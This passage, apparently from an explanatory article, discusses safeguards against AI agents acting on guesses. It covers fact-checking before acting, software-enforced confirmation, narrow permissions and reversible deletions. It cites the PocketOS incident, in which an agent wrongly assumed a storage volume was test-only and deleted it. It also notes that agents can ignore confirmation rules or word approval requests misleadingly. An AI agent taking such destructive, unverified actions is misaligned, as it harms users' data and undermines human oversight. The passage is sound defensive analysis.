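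None of these experiments trained a frontier model. The result from Shi and colleagues would be the easiest for a laboratory to apply. Their models declined far more unanswerable questions after being rewarded for answering "I don't know" on a tenth of their training problems.

### Safeguards for agents

The experiments above used questions with short answers, so they don't measure how often agents guess when editing files or running commands. An agent also can't always answer "I don't know", because it may be halfway through a task. The case for the following safeguards rests mainly on how they work and on incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, where an agent guessed that a storage volume belonged only to a test environment.

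An agent can replace a guess with a fact by reading the source before it acts. For example, if it is unsure whether two environments share a volume, it can ask the hosting service which ones use it. Like the instruction for the contracts, the instruction should name the action and the check, such as "Before you delete or overwrite anything, list what uses it, and quote the result." You can then see from the log whether the agent complied. Checking takes a few more tool calls, and it happens only if the agent recognises that the action calls for it. An agent that is confidently wrong might consider the check unnecessary.

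Confirmation before irreversible actions is reliable only if software enforces it, because an agent can break a prompt rule that requires confirmation just as it can break one against guessing. The software should hold the command until a person approves it, and it should take the details in the approval request from the hosting service. If the agent writes the request, it may ask, "Delete the unused staging volume?", and the person will approve the assumption that needed checking. If the request said that the production database was using the volume, the person would probably answer differently.

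If an agent runs 300 commands in a session and only two can't be undone, a person can reasonably read two approval requests but not 300. The developer therefore has to sort commands in advance, and may put a command that looks harmless on the wrong list.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a wrong guess even when nobody is watching the agent. If the PocketOS token had worked only for web domains, its intended use, Railway would have refused the delete command, whatever the agent believed about the volume. The agent would have guessed just as much, but it would have received an error message. The limits have to cover every credential the agent can reach, not just those it needs for its task.

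Restricting an agent's permissions also blocks some legitimate actions, which is the equivalent of losing correct answers. An agent without permission to delete volumes can't remove old ones, so someone has to do that by hand. Making deletions reversible partly avoids this problem. A recovery period like Railway's 48 hours lets an agent delete what it should and gives people time to notice when it has deleted something else. This doesn't help with actions that take effect outside the system, such as sending an email or making a payment.
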